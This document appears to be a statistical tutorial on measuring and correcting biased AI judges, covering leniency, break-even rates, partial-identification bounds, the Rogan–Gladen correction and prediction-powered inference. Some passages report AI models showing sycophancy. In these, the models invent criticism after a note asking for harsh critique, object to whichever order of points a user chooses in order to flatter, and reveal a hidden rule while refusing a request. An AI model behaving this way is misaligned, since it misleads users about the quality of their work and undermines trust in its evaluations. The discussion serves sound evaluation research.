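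In *Media Bias and Influence* (2008), the economists Knight and Chiang apply the same model to newspapers. They assume that a newspaper endorses the Democratic candidate if its information about the candidates' quality exceeds a threshold p, which is lower for a left-leaning newspaper. The information in a Democratic endorsement is proportional to φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p)), and in a Republican one to φ(p) / Φ(p), where φ is the height of the normal curve at p and Φ is the area to its left. For a neutral newspaper, with p at 0, both ratios are 0.80. For a left-leaning newspaper with p at −1, the ratio is 0.29 for a Democratic endorsement and 1.53 for a Republican one, so the Republican endorsement carries about five times as much information.

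Knight and Chiang compared this with survey data on 32,014 people from the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. Readers did respond more to credible endorsements, and hardly at all to those from extremely biased papers. According to Brown University (2011), the *New York Times* endorsement of Al Gore won over less than 1% of its readers, while surprising endorsements by the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Denver Post* had the largest effects. These data show that readers discount predictable endorsements, but not whether the surprising ones were right.

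### Why someone might prefer a biased adviser

If criticism means more when it comes from an adviser with a low bar for approval, a biased adviser may be more useful than a neutral one. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed that a rational political leader should sometimes seek advice that leans towards what they already favour, even when other advice is just as easy to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's model to three foreign policy decisions and explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harm in a way that one from a neutral adviser cannot.

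The two judges at the top of the threshold table show the effect. Suppose an editor will publish an article unless it is more likely bad than good, and 80% of submissions are good. A fail from the neutral judge lowers the probability that an article is good to 63%, so the editor still publishes it. The neutral judge therefore never changes the decision, and 20% of decisions are wrong. A fail from the lenient judge lowers the probability to 39%, so the editor rejects the article. Following the lenient judge reduces wrong decisions slightly, to 18.2%.

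If half of the submissions are good, the editor has no initial leaning and the neutral judge is better. Following it leads to the wrong decision 30% of the time, against 40% for the lenient judge. If 92.5% are good, neither judge can change the editor's mind, since even a submission that the lenient judge fails has a 66% chance of being good.

The best amount of bias is therefore limited. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extends Calvert's model to an adviser who chooses what to say in their own interest. A policy maker values a project at p + ε, where p is her own leaning and ε is an unknown that only the adviser sees, equally likely to be anywhere from −t to t. Suppose p = 6 and t = 10. A neutral adviser objects to the project whenever ε is below 0. The average ε is then −5, so the project is still worth 1 to the policy maker and she ignores the advice.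 An adviser who shares her leaning objects only when ε is below −6. The average is then −8, so the project is worth −2 and she drops it.

In this model, the ideal adviser has exactly the same leaning as the policy maker. An adviser with a leaning above 10 would recommend every project, so the recommendations would give her no information.

However, Suen (2004) points out in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* that like-minded advisers who give only coarse advice, such as yes or no, will mostly reinforce what a person already believes. If information takes money or effort to get, a mistaken belief can last indefinitely. A person who consults the lenient judge about their own ideas will usually hear "pass" and may stop asking before hearing a fail that would have mattered.

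### Random passes leave a fail unchanged

A judge can also be lenient because it sometimes passes an item without properly applying the criteria. Suppose that the neutral judge, which is right 70% of the time on both good and bad items, skips 60% of items and passes them all. It now passes 88% of good items and 72% of bad ones, so it looks lenient. But a fail can come only from the 40% of items that it graded, so a fail is still about 2.3 times as likely for a bad item as for a good one. It would be a mistake to give a fail extra weight because the judge rarely fails anything.

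Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, draw the same distinction for news reports. They use "filtering" for a shifted threshold and "distortion" for an outlet sometimes reporting the opposite of what it found. A small shift in the threshold barely reduces discrimination, whereas every random pass reduces it somewhat. If the neutral judge lowered its threshold until it passed 37% of bad items instead of 30%, J would fall from 0.41 to 0.40. If it reached 37% through random passes, J would fall to 0.37.

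A judge's error rates can't show which cause produced them. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) models a lenient judge as one that grades correctly with some probability and otherwise guesses, tending to guess "correct". In this model, the probability of grading correctly equals J. The lenient judge would grade 21% of items correctly and guess on the rest, passing 95% of those, which produces the same 96% and 25% as the low threshold.

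Rerunning the judge may help distinguish a low bar from skipped checks. If the judge has a low bar and a steady impression of each item, a failed item should usually fail again. If it instead passes a random 60% of items without checking them on each run, a failed item will pass on at least 60% of reruns. Reruns won't reveal skipping that depends on the item, such as when a judge always passes documents too long for it to handle.

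### Invented objections weaken a fail

A judge may also object to things that aren't wrong, perhaps because its instructions call for criticism or because criticism looks rigorous. Suppose the lenient judge now fails a random 10% of items and grades the rest as before. It then fails 13.6% of good items instead of 4%, and 32.5% of bad ones instead of 25%. Bad items are now only 2.4 times as likely to fail as good ones, down from 6.25 times.

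A few invented fails greatly weaken a fail as evidence because the judge used to fail so few good items. If the judge invented fails for even 5% of the items it would otherwise pass, the ratio for a fail would drop to 3.3 to 1, and at 20% it would drop to 1.7 to 1. A pass would still favor a good item by 1.28 to 1, since the invented fails remove good and bad items from the passes in equal proportion.

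Software can accidentally have the same effect. In the study by Jain and colleagues, about 9.7% of the judges' grades were missing, often because the output didn't follow the required format. If a program counts missing grades as fails, and grades are missing equally often for good and bad items, the evidence from the lenient judge's fail again weakens to 2.4 to 1. Anyone relying on a single fail should first check that the judge gave that grade and the program didn't fill it in.

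Instructions to be harsh can lead a judge to invent objections. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a student had asked Claude Opus 4.7 for strict grading, and the model saved a note that the student wanted "brutal, honest critique". When it later reviewed a sound business argument, it asserted a flaw in 10 of 10 trials with such a note and in none of 10 without. It praised the argument for wisely rejecting a false choice when it had no note, but called the same move a straw man when it had one. If a judge always objects to sound work, its objection isn't evidence of a flaw. However, this example involved only one argument, which the paper chose to illustrate overcriticism.

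*PRISM* (2026) measured how many of the flaws raised in AI peer reviews of scientific papers were invalid. The share was about 3.6% for Reviewer2 and 16.2% for CycleReviewer. Both figures are lower limits because the check was lenient, especially towards generic flaws. These rates are per flaw. If a review lists eight flaws, and each is independently invalid at these rates, the chance that at least one is invalid is 25% for Reviewer2 and 76% for CycleReviewer. A verdict that any one flaw can trigger is therefore much less reliable than the individual flaws.

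Detail is weak evidence that an objection is correct. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) examined AI reviewers of mathematical solutions and found that some confidently replaced valid work with errors. On a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, one reviewer cited an exact formula without justifying it, and the formula gave 42 instead of the correct 38. Praise could be equally uninformative, as when the weakest reviewer endorsed a solution with the answer 6 by restating its reasoning, though the correct answer was 133. *RTLReviewBench* advises treating a reviewer's explanations as claims to verify, especially if the reviewer rejects often.

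### Disagreement as flattery

Willems argues that disagreement from a language model is reassuring. In a long conversation, a model kept accepting his premises, and he trusted it less with each turn until it rejected one. "Agreement is informative only when disagreement is a credible outcome," he writes. He says the rejection showed only that the model could disagree, and that the rest of the conversation could still be wrong. He also thinks a critic told to find flaws will find them in anything, and would rather have the model assess the evidence before it learns what the user believes.

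Goedecke, in *Advanced AI sycophancy*, suspects that newer models flatter clever users by disagreeing with them, because such users dislike open praise but enjoy objections they can easily answer. When he asked for comments on drafts, a model would sometimes suggest changing the order of his points from A, B, C to B, A, C. If he then showed the reordered draft to a fresh copy of the model, it would sometimes suggest changing them back. If the model objects to whichever order he uses, its objection is not evidence of which order is better.

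Both are personal observations, and neither writer measured how often a model objects to good work and to bad. The observations conflict less than they seem to. Willems's point is that a single objection rules out a judge that passes everything. But one objection can't show that the judge objects more often to bad work than to good, and Goedecke doubts that the judge does.

Current tests of sycophancy may not settle this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists seven ways sycophancy can appear in a response, including open agreement, omitted criticism and undue deference. An objection made to please the user isn't among them. The list does include giving up a sound position when the user pushes back without a new argument, which suggests a test. A tester can give the judge some items with a known flaw and some without, answer each objection with an empty rebuttal, and see whether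 the judge withdraws it.

Suppose the lenient judge invents objections to 10% of items, and that after an empty rebuttal it stands by 20% of the invented objections and 80% of those that came from actually grading the item. An objection that survives the rebuttal then counts 4.1 to 1 for "bad", up from 2.4 to 1 before the test. If the judge gave up both kinds equally often, a surviving objection would still count 2.4 to 1.

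## Using a biased average as an upper or lower bound

A judge that reads its rubric literally seems to offer an easy bound. Suppose a rubric tells the judge to fail any answer that makes a false claim about a certain drug, and an answer discusses a different drug. The judge may notice that the answer misses the question and still pass it, because the answer makes no false claim about the drug named in the rubric. If literal reading can make the judge pass bad answers but never fail good ones, the judge's failure rate is a lower bound on the true failure rate. By the same reasoning, a judge that follows the spirit of the rubric would give an upper bound.

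The first half of this argument works only if a literal judge never fails a good answer, which means that q1 is 100%. But a rubric can demand too much as well as too little. If it requires an answer to "name three sources", a literal judge will fail a good answer that links to three sources without naming them.

Real judges make both kinds of mistake. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with human annotators on 2,458 checks. Each check asked whether a research report, or the record of a coding agent's work, met one requirement. The strongest models sometimes accepted partial evidence as full compliance and sometimes added requirements that the rubric didn't contain, such as specific wording. GPT-5.4 was lenient on research reports but strict on coding records, where it often treated optional conditions as compulsory.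 Claude Opus 4.7 was strict on reports and lenient on coding records.

A judge that follows the spirit of a rubric can also pass bad work. In an example that Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, a coding assistant had hidden instructions to protect secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but cited the rule. Under the rubric, the judge had to decide whether the assistant had avoided quoting its hidden instructions. The judge passed the response because the assistant had refused to reveal secrets.

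### The break-even rate

As the earlier example of 1,000 items showed, a judge's average is too high only when the true rate is below the judge's break-even rate. To find that rate for any judge, subtract θ from both sides of the formula for the judged rate, which gives the error in the average:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1)

The first term counts the wrong passes and the second the wrong fails. They cancel when θ is at the break-even rate:

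break-even rate = (1 − q0) / [(1 − q0) + (1 − q1)]

For the lenient judge in the earlier examples, this is 0.75 / 0.79, or 94.9%. The table compares this judge with five others. The rates for Gemini come from Jain and colleagues, those for the two Claude models and GPT-5.4 come from Sun and colleagues' full set, and the "textbook" judge is an illustration by Lee and colleagues.

| Judge | q1 | q0 | Break-even rate |
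|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 96% | 25% | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 88.7% |
| Textbook judge | 90% | 70% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 40.1% |

Jain and colleagues had people check the programming feedback written by six models, and the share of valid feedback ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%. A judge with the lenient judge's error rates would overstate that share for five of the models and slightly understate it for the best one. A judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rates would understate it for all six, because their true rates are all above its break-even rate. Its pass rate is therefore not a safe upper bound here, even though it passes nearly half of all bad feedback. It would pass about 79% of the feedback from the weakest model, whose true rate was 86.5%.

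Someone who holds only verdicts doesn't know θ, so they can't compare it directly with the break-even rate. Fortunately, they can use p instead. If t is the break-even rate, the formula can be rearranged as:

p − t = J × (θ − t)

As long as J is above 0, an imperfect judge's average p lies between the true rate θ and the judge's break-even rate t. The lenient judge's break-even rate is 94.9%. If it passes 90% of items, the true rate must be below 90% (it is 71%). If it passes 95.8%, the true rate must be above 95.8% (it is 99%).

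The break-even rate t depends only on the ratio between the two error rates, so this check doesn't require knowing either rate itself. If a judge wrongly passes bad items at least nine times as often as it wrongly fails good ones, t is at least 90%, and any average below 90% is an upper bound on the true rate.

### What the direction of a bias establishes by itself

People often know that a judge is lenient but not by how much. A lenient judge errs more often on bad items than on good ones, so its break-even rate, the true share of good items at which its errors cancel out, is above 50%. If it passes fewer than half of the items, its pass rate is therefore an upper bound on the true rate. Similarly, if a strict judge passes more than half, its pass rate is a lower bound. Both rules assume that the judge passes good items at least as often as bad ones.

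Lenient judges usually pass more than half of the items they grade, and in that case their leniency alone puts no bound on the true share of good items. For example, a judge that passes a random 95% of items without reading them is very lenient, since it passes 95% of bad items and fails only 5% of good ones. But it would pass 95% whether all the items were good or none were. Unless something rules out a judge like this, a 95% pass rate is compatible with any true rate from 0 to 100%.

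*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The common assumption that good items pass at least as often as bad ones does not narrow the possible values of θ, the share of good items, because it allows the two pass rates to be equal. If the judge passes a share p of the good items and the same share p of the bad ones, the overall pass rate is θp + (1 − θ)p, which equals p for every value of θ. The same argument applies to repeated verdicts or verdicts from several models, since the whole pattern of verdicts could be unrelated to quality.

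Collecting more verdicts doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues consider methods that always report an interval, cover the true rate at least 95% of the time, and don't rule out uninformative judges. They show that any such method must report the full range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time. Assuming that the judge passes good items more often than bad ones doesn't help much, because a judge that does so by only a hundredth of a point satisfies the assumption and is nearly as useless as an uninformative one.

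Economists have met the same difficulty in survey data. In *Identifying the Effects of SNAP (Food Stamps) on Child Health Outcomes*, Kreider, Pepper and colleagues studied food stamps, which many American households receive but don't report. The direction of this error was well known but the number of errors wasn't, so they used administrative caseload records to put a limit on how many there could be. Under their weakest assumptions, they couldn't tell whether food stamps made children's health better or worse, though their strongest assumptions pointed to an improvement. Better data on misreporting alone wouldn't have settled the question, because they also had to account for how households select into the program.

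### Bounds from floors on sensitivity and specificity

A judge's average can be used to bound the true average once a limit on the judge's errors has been established. Partial identification means working out which values remain possible under such limits, without adding the assumptions needed for a single estimate. The economist Charles Manski did much to develop it.

Suppose that tests show the judge passes at least a share a of good items and fails at least a share b of bad ones. Chen and colleagues then derive these limits:

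(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a

with any value below 0 or above 1 cut off at that point. The proof is short. Good items that the judge passes make up at least θ × a of all items. The total share of passes can't be smaller than that, so p ≥ θa, which gives the upper limit. Bad items that the judge fails make up at least (1 − θ) × b of all items. The total share of fails can't be smaller than that, so 1 − p ≥ (1 − θ)b, which gives the lower limit.

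If a judge passes 95% of items, q1 is at least 96%, and q0 is at least 25%, then the true rate is between 0.20 / 0.25 = 80% and 0.95 / 0.96 ≈ 99%.

Chen and colleagues prove that these assumptions and one judge's pass rate can't support a narrower range. Each end corresponds to a judge that could exist:

- If the true rate is 80%, the judge passes every good item and catches exactly a quarter of the bad ones. A quarter of 20% is the 5% that it failed.
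- If the true rate is 99%, the judge catches every bad item and wrongly fails 4% of the good ones. The 1% and the 4% together make up the 5%.

The lower limit is far below 95% because the judge's specificity is low. If the judge catches only one bad item in four, each fail could represent four bad items. If it had failed a quarter or more of the items, the lower limit would have been zero. If q0 were known to be at least 80%, the same pass rate would give a lower limit of 93.8%.

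The judged rate always falls within these limits, because a floor on the judge's accuracy doesn't rule out a perfect judge. Floors alone therefore can't show that an average is too high. To show that, the tester also needs evidence of a ceiling on the judge's accuracy. If tests show that the judge catches no more than 30% of bad items, the upper limit drops from 99% to 96.2%.

People who trust a judge's measured error rates exactly can solve for θ and get a single estimate, as the next section explains. A floor doesn't require constant error rates. It still holds if the judge does better on the new items than it did in testing, but it fails if the judge does worse, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on the hard cases collected by Sun and colleagues. A tester can measure q0 separately for each kind of failure and use the lowest figure, which is a valid floor for any mix of those kinds.

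### When one kind of error is rare

Bounding a rate from one side requires a limit on only one kind of judge error. Suppose a judge flags 12% of a system's outputs as bad and wrongly flags at most 2% of the good ones. If B is the share of outputs that are really bad, the flagged share can't exceed B + 0.02 × (1 − B). So B must be at least 0.10 / 0.98, or about 10.2%, however many bad outputs the judge misses.

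The 2% is easy to misread because it could be a share of good outputs or a share of flags. If at most 2% of the judge's *flags* are false, then at least 11.8% of all outputs are bad (98% of the 12% flagged). Chen and colleagues give both versions. The version based on flags gives a tighter bound, but the share of flags that are false depends on how many outputs are bad. For example, if a judge flags half of bad outputs and 2% of good ones, 96% of its flags are correct when half of all outputs are bad, but only 34% are correct when 2% of outputs are bad.

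Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, applies similar reasoning to early COVID-19 data. He assumes that the swab tests gave no false positives, so the positive rate among people tested is a lower bound on the share of them who were infected. An upper bound requires an assumption about the infections that the tests missed. Manski and Molinari had assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct. Stoye objects that this assumption would imply that 10% to 40% of the people tested were infected even if every test came back negative.

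If 10% of tests are positive, the same assumption puts the infected share between 19% and 46%. It also implies that the test catches only 22% to 53% of infections, far below what medical research suggested. Stoye prefers to assume directly that the test catches 70% to 95% of infections, which gives an infected share of 10.5% to 14.3% at the same positive rate. Likewise, assuming that at least 90% of an AI judge's passes are right means assuming most of what one wanted to find out, whereas setting a floor on q0 requires no assumption about how many items are bad.

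It is rarely safe to assume that an AI judge raises no false flags, but requiring checkable evidence can make this nearly true. For example, if the judge must support each fail with a test case that crashes the program, and ordinary software runs the test, a fail counts only when the fault is real. The number of confirmed fails is then a lower bound on the number of bad programs. The judge can still miss any number of faults, so its passes don't give an upper bound.

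### A limit on all errors together

Sometimes the only available figure on a judge's errors is its overall accuracy. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, show how to bound the true rate when at most a share λ of data points are wrong. If the errors can fall anywhere, the true pass rate is between p − λ and p + λ, where p is the observed pass rate and the bounds are capped at 0% and 100%. If a judge passes 95% of items and at most 10% of its verdicts are wrong, the true rate is between 85% and 100%. The upper limit is uninformative here because the judge failed only 5% of items, and all of those verdicts could be wrong.

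The range narrows if the errors are unrelated to the items' quality. Suppose the judge grades at least 90% of items correctly and gives arbitrary verdicts on the rest, which are a random sample of all items. The lower limit is then (0.95 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 94.4%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, calls such data "contaminated" and data with unrestricted errors "corrupted". AI judges' verdicts are usually corrupted in this sense, since the judges tend to err much more on bad items than on good ones.

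The published version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), argues for bounds in terms of robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points can't change much. Under the error models used there, the data don't determine the true value, however large the sample. In the working paper, Horowitz and Manski conclude that it is more natural to estimate the bounds than to pick a single number inside them.

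Accuracy is an unreliable source for λ, though, because it changes with the mix of items. The lenient judge is 90.7% accurate when 92.5% of items are good, which suggests a λ of 9.3%. Suppose someone uses that figure on a new set in which only half of the items are good. The judge passes 85.5% of this set and gets 39.5% of its verdicts wrong. A λ of 9.3% gives a bound of 76% to 95%, far above the true rate of 50%.

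Floors on q1 and q0 still hold after the change. Floors of 96% for q1 and 25% for q0 give a range of 42% to 89%, which is wide but includes the true value. Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, likewise restricts the misclassification probabilities themselves, and Chen and colleagues describe their own bounds as part of this family.

Missing verdicts also need bounds, because dropping the ungraded items from the count would hide uncertainty about the overall rate. Stoye allows the infection rate among untested people to be anything from 0% to 100% unless he has evidence about who got tested, and the same approach works for items that a judge refused to grade. Suppose that 9.7% of verdicts are missing, as in the study by Jain and colleagues, and that the floors put the true rate among the graded items between 80% and 99%. The overall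 rate could then be anywhere from 72%, if all the ungraded items are bad, to 99.1%, if they are all good.

### How sampling error widens a bound

Floors on q1 and q0 come from a limited number of labeled items, so the measured rates can't serve as floors, because the true rate would be lower about half the time. The usual remedy is to use the lower end of a confidence interval for each rate.

The table shows the effect when a judge passes 95% of items and its measured rates are 96% and 25%. Each floor is the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval and has roughly a 2.5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high is at most about 5%.

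| Labeled items of each kind | Floor on q1 | Floor on q0 | Bounds on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.2% | 17.5% | 71.5% to 100% |
| 200 | 92.3% | 19.5% | 74.4% to 100% |
| 2,000 | 95.0% | 23.2% | 78.4% to 99.9% |
| Rates known exactly | 96% | 25% | 80.0% to 99.0% |

The upper limit disappears once the floor on q1 falls below the judged rate, because every item the judge failed could then be a good one. Restoring it takes more than 1,800 good items. The lower limit is more robust, but it would fall to 55% if there were only 20 bad items and the judge caught 5 of them.

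Error in p also moves the lower limit, by 1/b points for every point of error, which is 4 points for this judge. If the 95% came from a sample of 1,000 items, p could plausibly be 93.5%, and the lower limit would then be 74% instead of 80%, even if the error rates were known exactly.

The bounds can be fairly narrow when the judge is good and the calibration set is large. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 labeled 56.2% toxic. It correctly labeled 79.5% of the toxic responses and 87.1% of the others. Treating these rates as minimums puts the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Replacing them with cautious lower limits, chosen to hold for three models at once, widens the range to 46.8%–74.4%. Chen and colleagues measured the error rates and the share of positive labels on the same responses, and they note that a fully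 honest analysis would use a separate set for each.

When the thing being counted is rare, sampling error can make a bound uninformative. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reanalyzed an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive. The test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples known to be negative, or 0.5%. If that rate were exact, at least 1% of the people tested had been infected. But 2 in 401 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.8%, which could account for every positive result. The reanalysis found that the data couldn't exclude an infection rate of zero, although zero was implausible. The same problem arises when a judge flags 1.5% of outputs as dangerous and its false-positive rate was estimated from a similarly small sample.

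If a judge wrongly fails none of 100 good items in testing, its true rate of wrong fails could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. In the earlier example, where the judge flagged 12% of outputs, allowing for a 3% rate would reduce the lower bound from 12% to 9.3%. To support the 2% limit used in that example, the judge would need to pass about 150 good items without a wrong fail.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses narrower, 75% intervals for the error rates to steady a single estimate of the failure rate when human labels are scarce. According to the paper, intervals that are too tight bias the estimate, while intervals that are too loose barely improve it. This trade-off is sensible for an estimate but not for a guarantee, because if each of two independent intervals has a 75% chance of containing the true error rate,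 both do so only 56% of the time.

People often need a bound to decide whether a system is good enough to release. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the limits on the judge's errors into a test for that decision. Suppose that at most a share L of outputs may be bad. At exactly that limit, the judge would be expected to flag a share f = L × q0 + (1 − L) × (1 − q1). To keep the chance of approving a system at the limit to about 5%, the observed share of flags must be below:

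f − 1.645 × √[f(1 − f)/n + L² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + (1 − L)² × q1(1 − q1)/m1]

Here n is the number of outputs the judge grades, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good calibration items. The last two terms under the root account for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

With the lenient judge, a 10% limit, 10,000 graded outputs and 200 calibration items of each kind, f is 6.1% and the threshold is about 3.95%. But the judge wrongly flags 4% of good outputs, so even a flawless system would fail more often than it passed. If the error rates were known exactly, the threshold would be 5.7%, and a flawless system would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they tried.

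A better judge makes the test usable. If q1 and q0 are both 87%, the threshold is 16.8%, and a system passes at least half of the time if no more than about 5% of its outputs are bad. Feng and colleagues work out how good a judge must be before its verdicts add anything to a direct test on human labels. The lenient judge is well below that level, since people could label 400 randomly chosen outputs and approve a system if fewer than about 7.5% of them are bad.

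## Correcting a biased average with human labels

Limits on a judge's errors are enough to bound the true rate. Someone who has measured q1 and q0 on human-labeled items can solve for the rate itself.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The formula for the judged rate, p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0), can be rearranged as:

p = (1 − q0) + θ × J

If every item were bad, the judge would still pass a share 1 − q0 of them. Each point of true quality then adds J points to the judged rate. Subtracting the first part and dividing by J leaves the true rate:

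θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gives this adjustment for medical tests, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges.

If the lenient judge from the earlier examples passes 95% of items, the corrected rate is 0.20 / 0.21, or 95.2%. The correction changes almost nothing because 95% is very close to this judge's break-even rate. But a small change in q1 changes the answer a great deal:

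| q1 | q0 | J | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 25% | 0.23 | 87.0% |
| 96% | 25% | 0.21 | 95.2% |
| 95% | 25% | 0.20 | 100% |
| 94% | 25% | 0.19 | 105.3% |

A test on 100 good items can't tell these rows apart, because 96 passes are compatible with a q1 anywhere from 90% to 98%.

Dividing by J magnifies errors in the inputs. Here, an error of one point in p moves the result by 1/J, or 4.8 points. An error of one point in q1 moves it by θ/J, or 4.5 points, and an error of one point in q0 moves it by (1 − θ)/J, or 0.2 points. J is small because the judge's q0 is low, but when nearly all items are good, measuring q1 precisely matters far more than measuring q0 precisely.

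### Corrected rates below 0% or above 100%

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that an impossible result means that no true rate could have produced the judged rate with those error rates. A judge with J above 0 passes a share 1 − q0 of items if all are bad and q1 if all are good, so the judged rate p must lie between these values. For the lenient judge, that range is 75% to 96%.

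*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether titles recommended by four language models existed in the catalog. On MovieLens, a film catalog, the judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's titles as nonexistent. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four rates were below zero.

The study's figures imply that the negative rates came from q1. The judge wrongly rejected one of 40 real films, which puts q1 at 97.5%, and it passed between 98.0% and 99.4% of the titles from three of the models. A judged rate above q1 gives a corrected rate above 100% whatever q0 is. Ravikumar instead attributes the negative rates to the calibration set, which had only three nonexistent films. That does leave q0 almost unknown, since a judge that catches all three could still have a q0 as low as 44%. On a catalog of toys, with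 41 nonexistent titles among 78 labels, the correction gave usable figures and widened the range across the four models from 49–61% to 44–65%.

Replacing an impossible result with 0% or 100% hides the problem. The cause may be chance in a small calibration set, or error rates that don't carry over to the new items.

### Putting the uncertainty of q1 and q0 into the interval

An interval for the corrected rate has to reflect three samples: the n items that the judge graded, the m0 bad calibration items and the m1 good ones. The standard error is:

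√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J

Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the graded items, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. With 1,000 verdicts and 200 calibration items of each kind, the lenient judge's corrected rate of 95.2% has an interval from 82% to 100%. Nearly 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in q1.

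A different mix of calibration items can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten items of each kind first, to get rough error rates, and then aiming for this ratio of bad to good items:

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

For the lenient judge, 400 labels would cover 74 bad items and 326 good ones. This split would raise the lower end of the interval from 82% to 84%.

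In simulations with a judge whose q1 was 90% and q0 was 70%, an interval built from the raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues then tested the method with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials for each of six models, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

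A small calibration set can make a corrected estimate very uncertain. In a medical example, Edwards and colleagues corrected an HIV survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) had positive rapid tests. The correction reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the corrected estimate's variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 samples without HIV.

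The correction can therefore do more harm than good. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the lenient judge passed 94.4% when 92.5% were good, an error of about 2 points. Correcting with 200 calibration items of each kind removes that bias but introduces a standard error of 7 points, so the corrected figure will usually be further from the truth than the raw one. If only half of the items were good, the judge would pass 85.5% of them, and a correction with a standard error of about 10 points would be a big improvement. Someone with only the verdicts can compare p with the judge's break-even rate, because the bias grows with the distance between them.

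### Error rates that depend on the kind of item

The correction can also fail when the calibration set and the set being graded contain different mixes of items. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good answers of any length but catches 60% of bad short answers and only 20% of bad long ones. A calibration set with equal numbers of short and long bad answers gives a q0 of 40%. If 80% of the new answers are long, and 80% of the answers of each length are good, the judge passes 90.4% of them. The correction lowers this to 86.9%, which is still above the true rate of 80%.

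Lee and colleagues propose measuring the error rates separately for each kind of item, correcting each group, and then averaging. In this example, the corrected figure for both groups is exactly 80%. However, each group has a smaller calibration set, and J is only 0.15 for the long answers.

The same approach works for grades with more than two levels. The two error rates become a table showing how often the judge gives each grade to items that deserve each grade, and the correction inverts that table. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-level scale, with a judge that avoided extreme grades. It gave a "weak accept" to about 312 papers when only 250 deserved one. With 200 calibration papers, the correction reduced that count to about 265. A table for six grades has 30 separate error rates to estimate, so analysts may have to merge rare grades.

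### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels on a random sample to measure the error in the judge's average, then subtracts that error from the judge's average on the large set. It doesn't need q1 or q0.

For example, a lenient judge passes 94.4% of 10,000 items. People label another 200 items, drawn at random from the same source, and pass 186 of them (93%). The judge passes 192 of those 200 (96%). On the sample, the judge's pass rate is 3 points too high, so the PPI estimate is 94.4% − 3%, or 91.4%.

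The same estimate can be written with the human average first:

PPI estimate = human average + (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labeled items)

The judge passed a larger share of the 200 labeled items than of the 10,000, which suggests that the labeled sample happened to be slightly better than average. PPI therefore lowers the human average by the full difference of 1.6 points. That adjustment is too large for a judge this weak, because random variation in its errors could easily account for the difference.

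PPI++ multiplies the difference by a weight, λ:

PPI++ estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labeled items)

The estimate is the human average alone when λ is 0 and plain PPI when λ is 1. The best λ is the covariance between verdicts and human labels divided by the variance of the verdicts, reduced slightly if the large set isn't much larger than the labeled one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for pass/fail verdicts, this ratio equals the probability that an item is good if the judge passes it minus the probability that it is good if the judge fails it. For the lenient judge, those probabilities are 94.0% and 66.4% when 92.5% of items are good, so λ is about 0.27. The PPI++ estimate is then 93% − 0.27 × 1.6%, or 92.6%.

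### What each method assumes about the calibration set

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that q1 and q0 are the same in the calibration set as in the items being graded. The share of good items can differ between the two, so a tester can collect extra bad items or reuse an old calibration set. PPI and PPI++ assume that the labeled items are a random sample of the same kind of items the judge is grading, but they make no assumption about how the judge errs.

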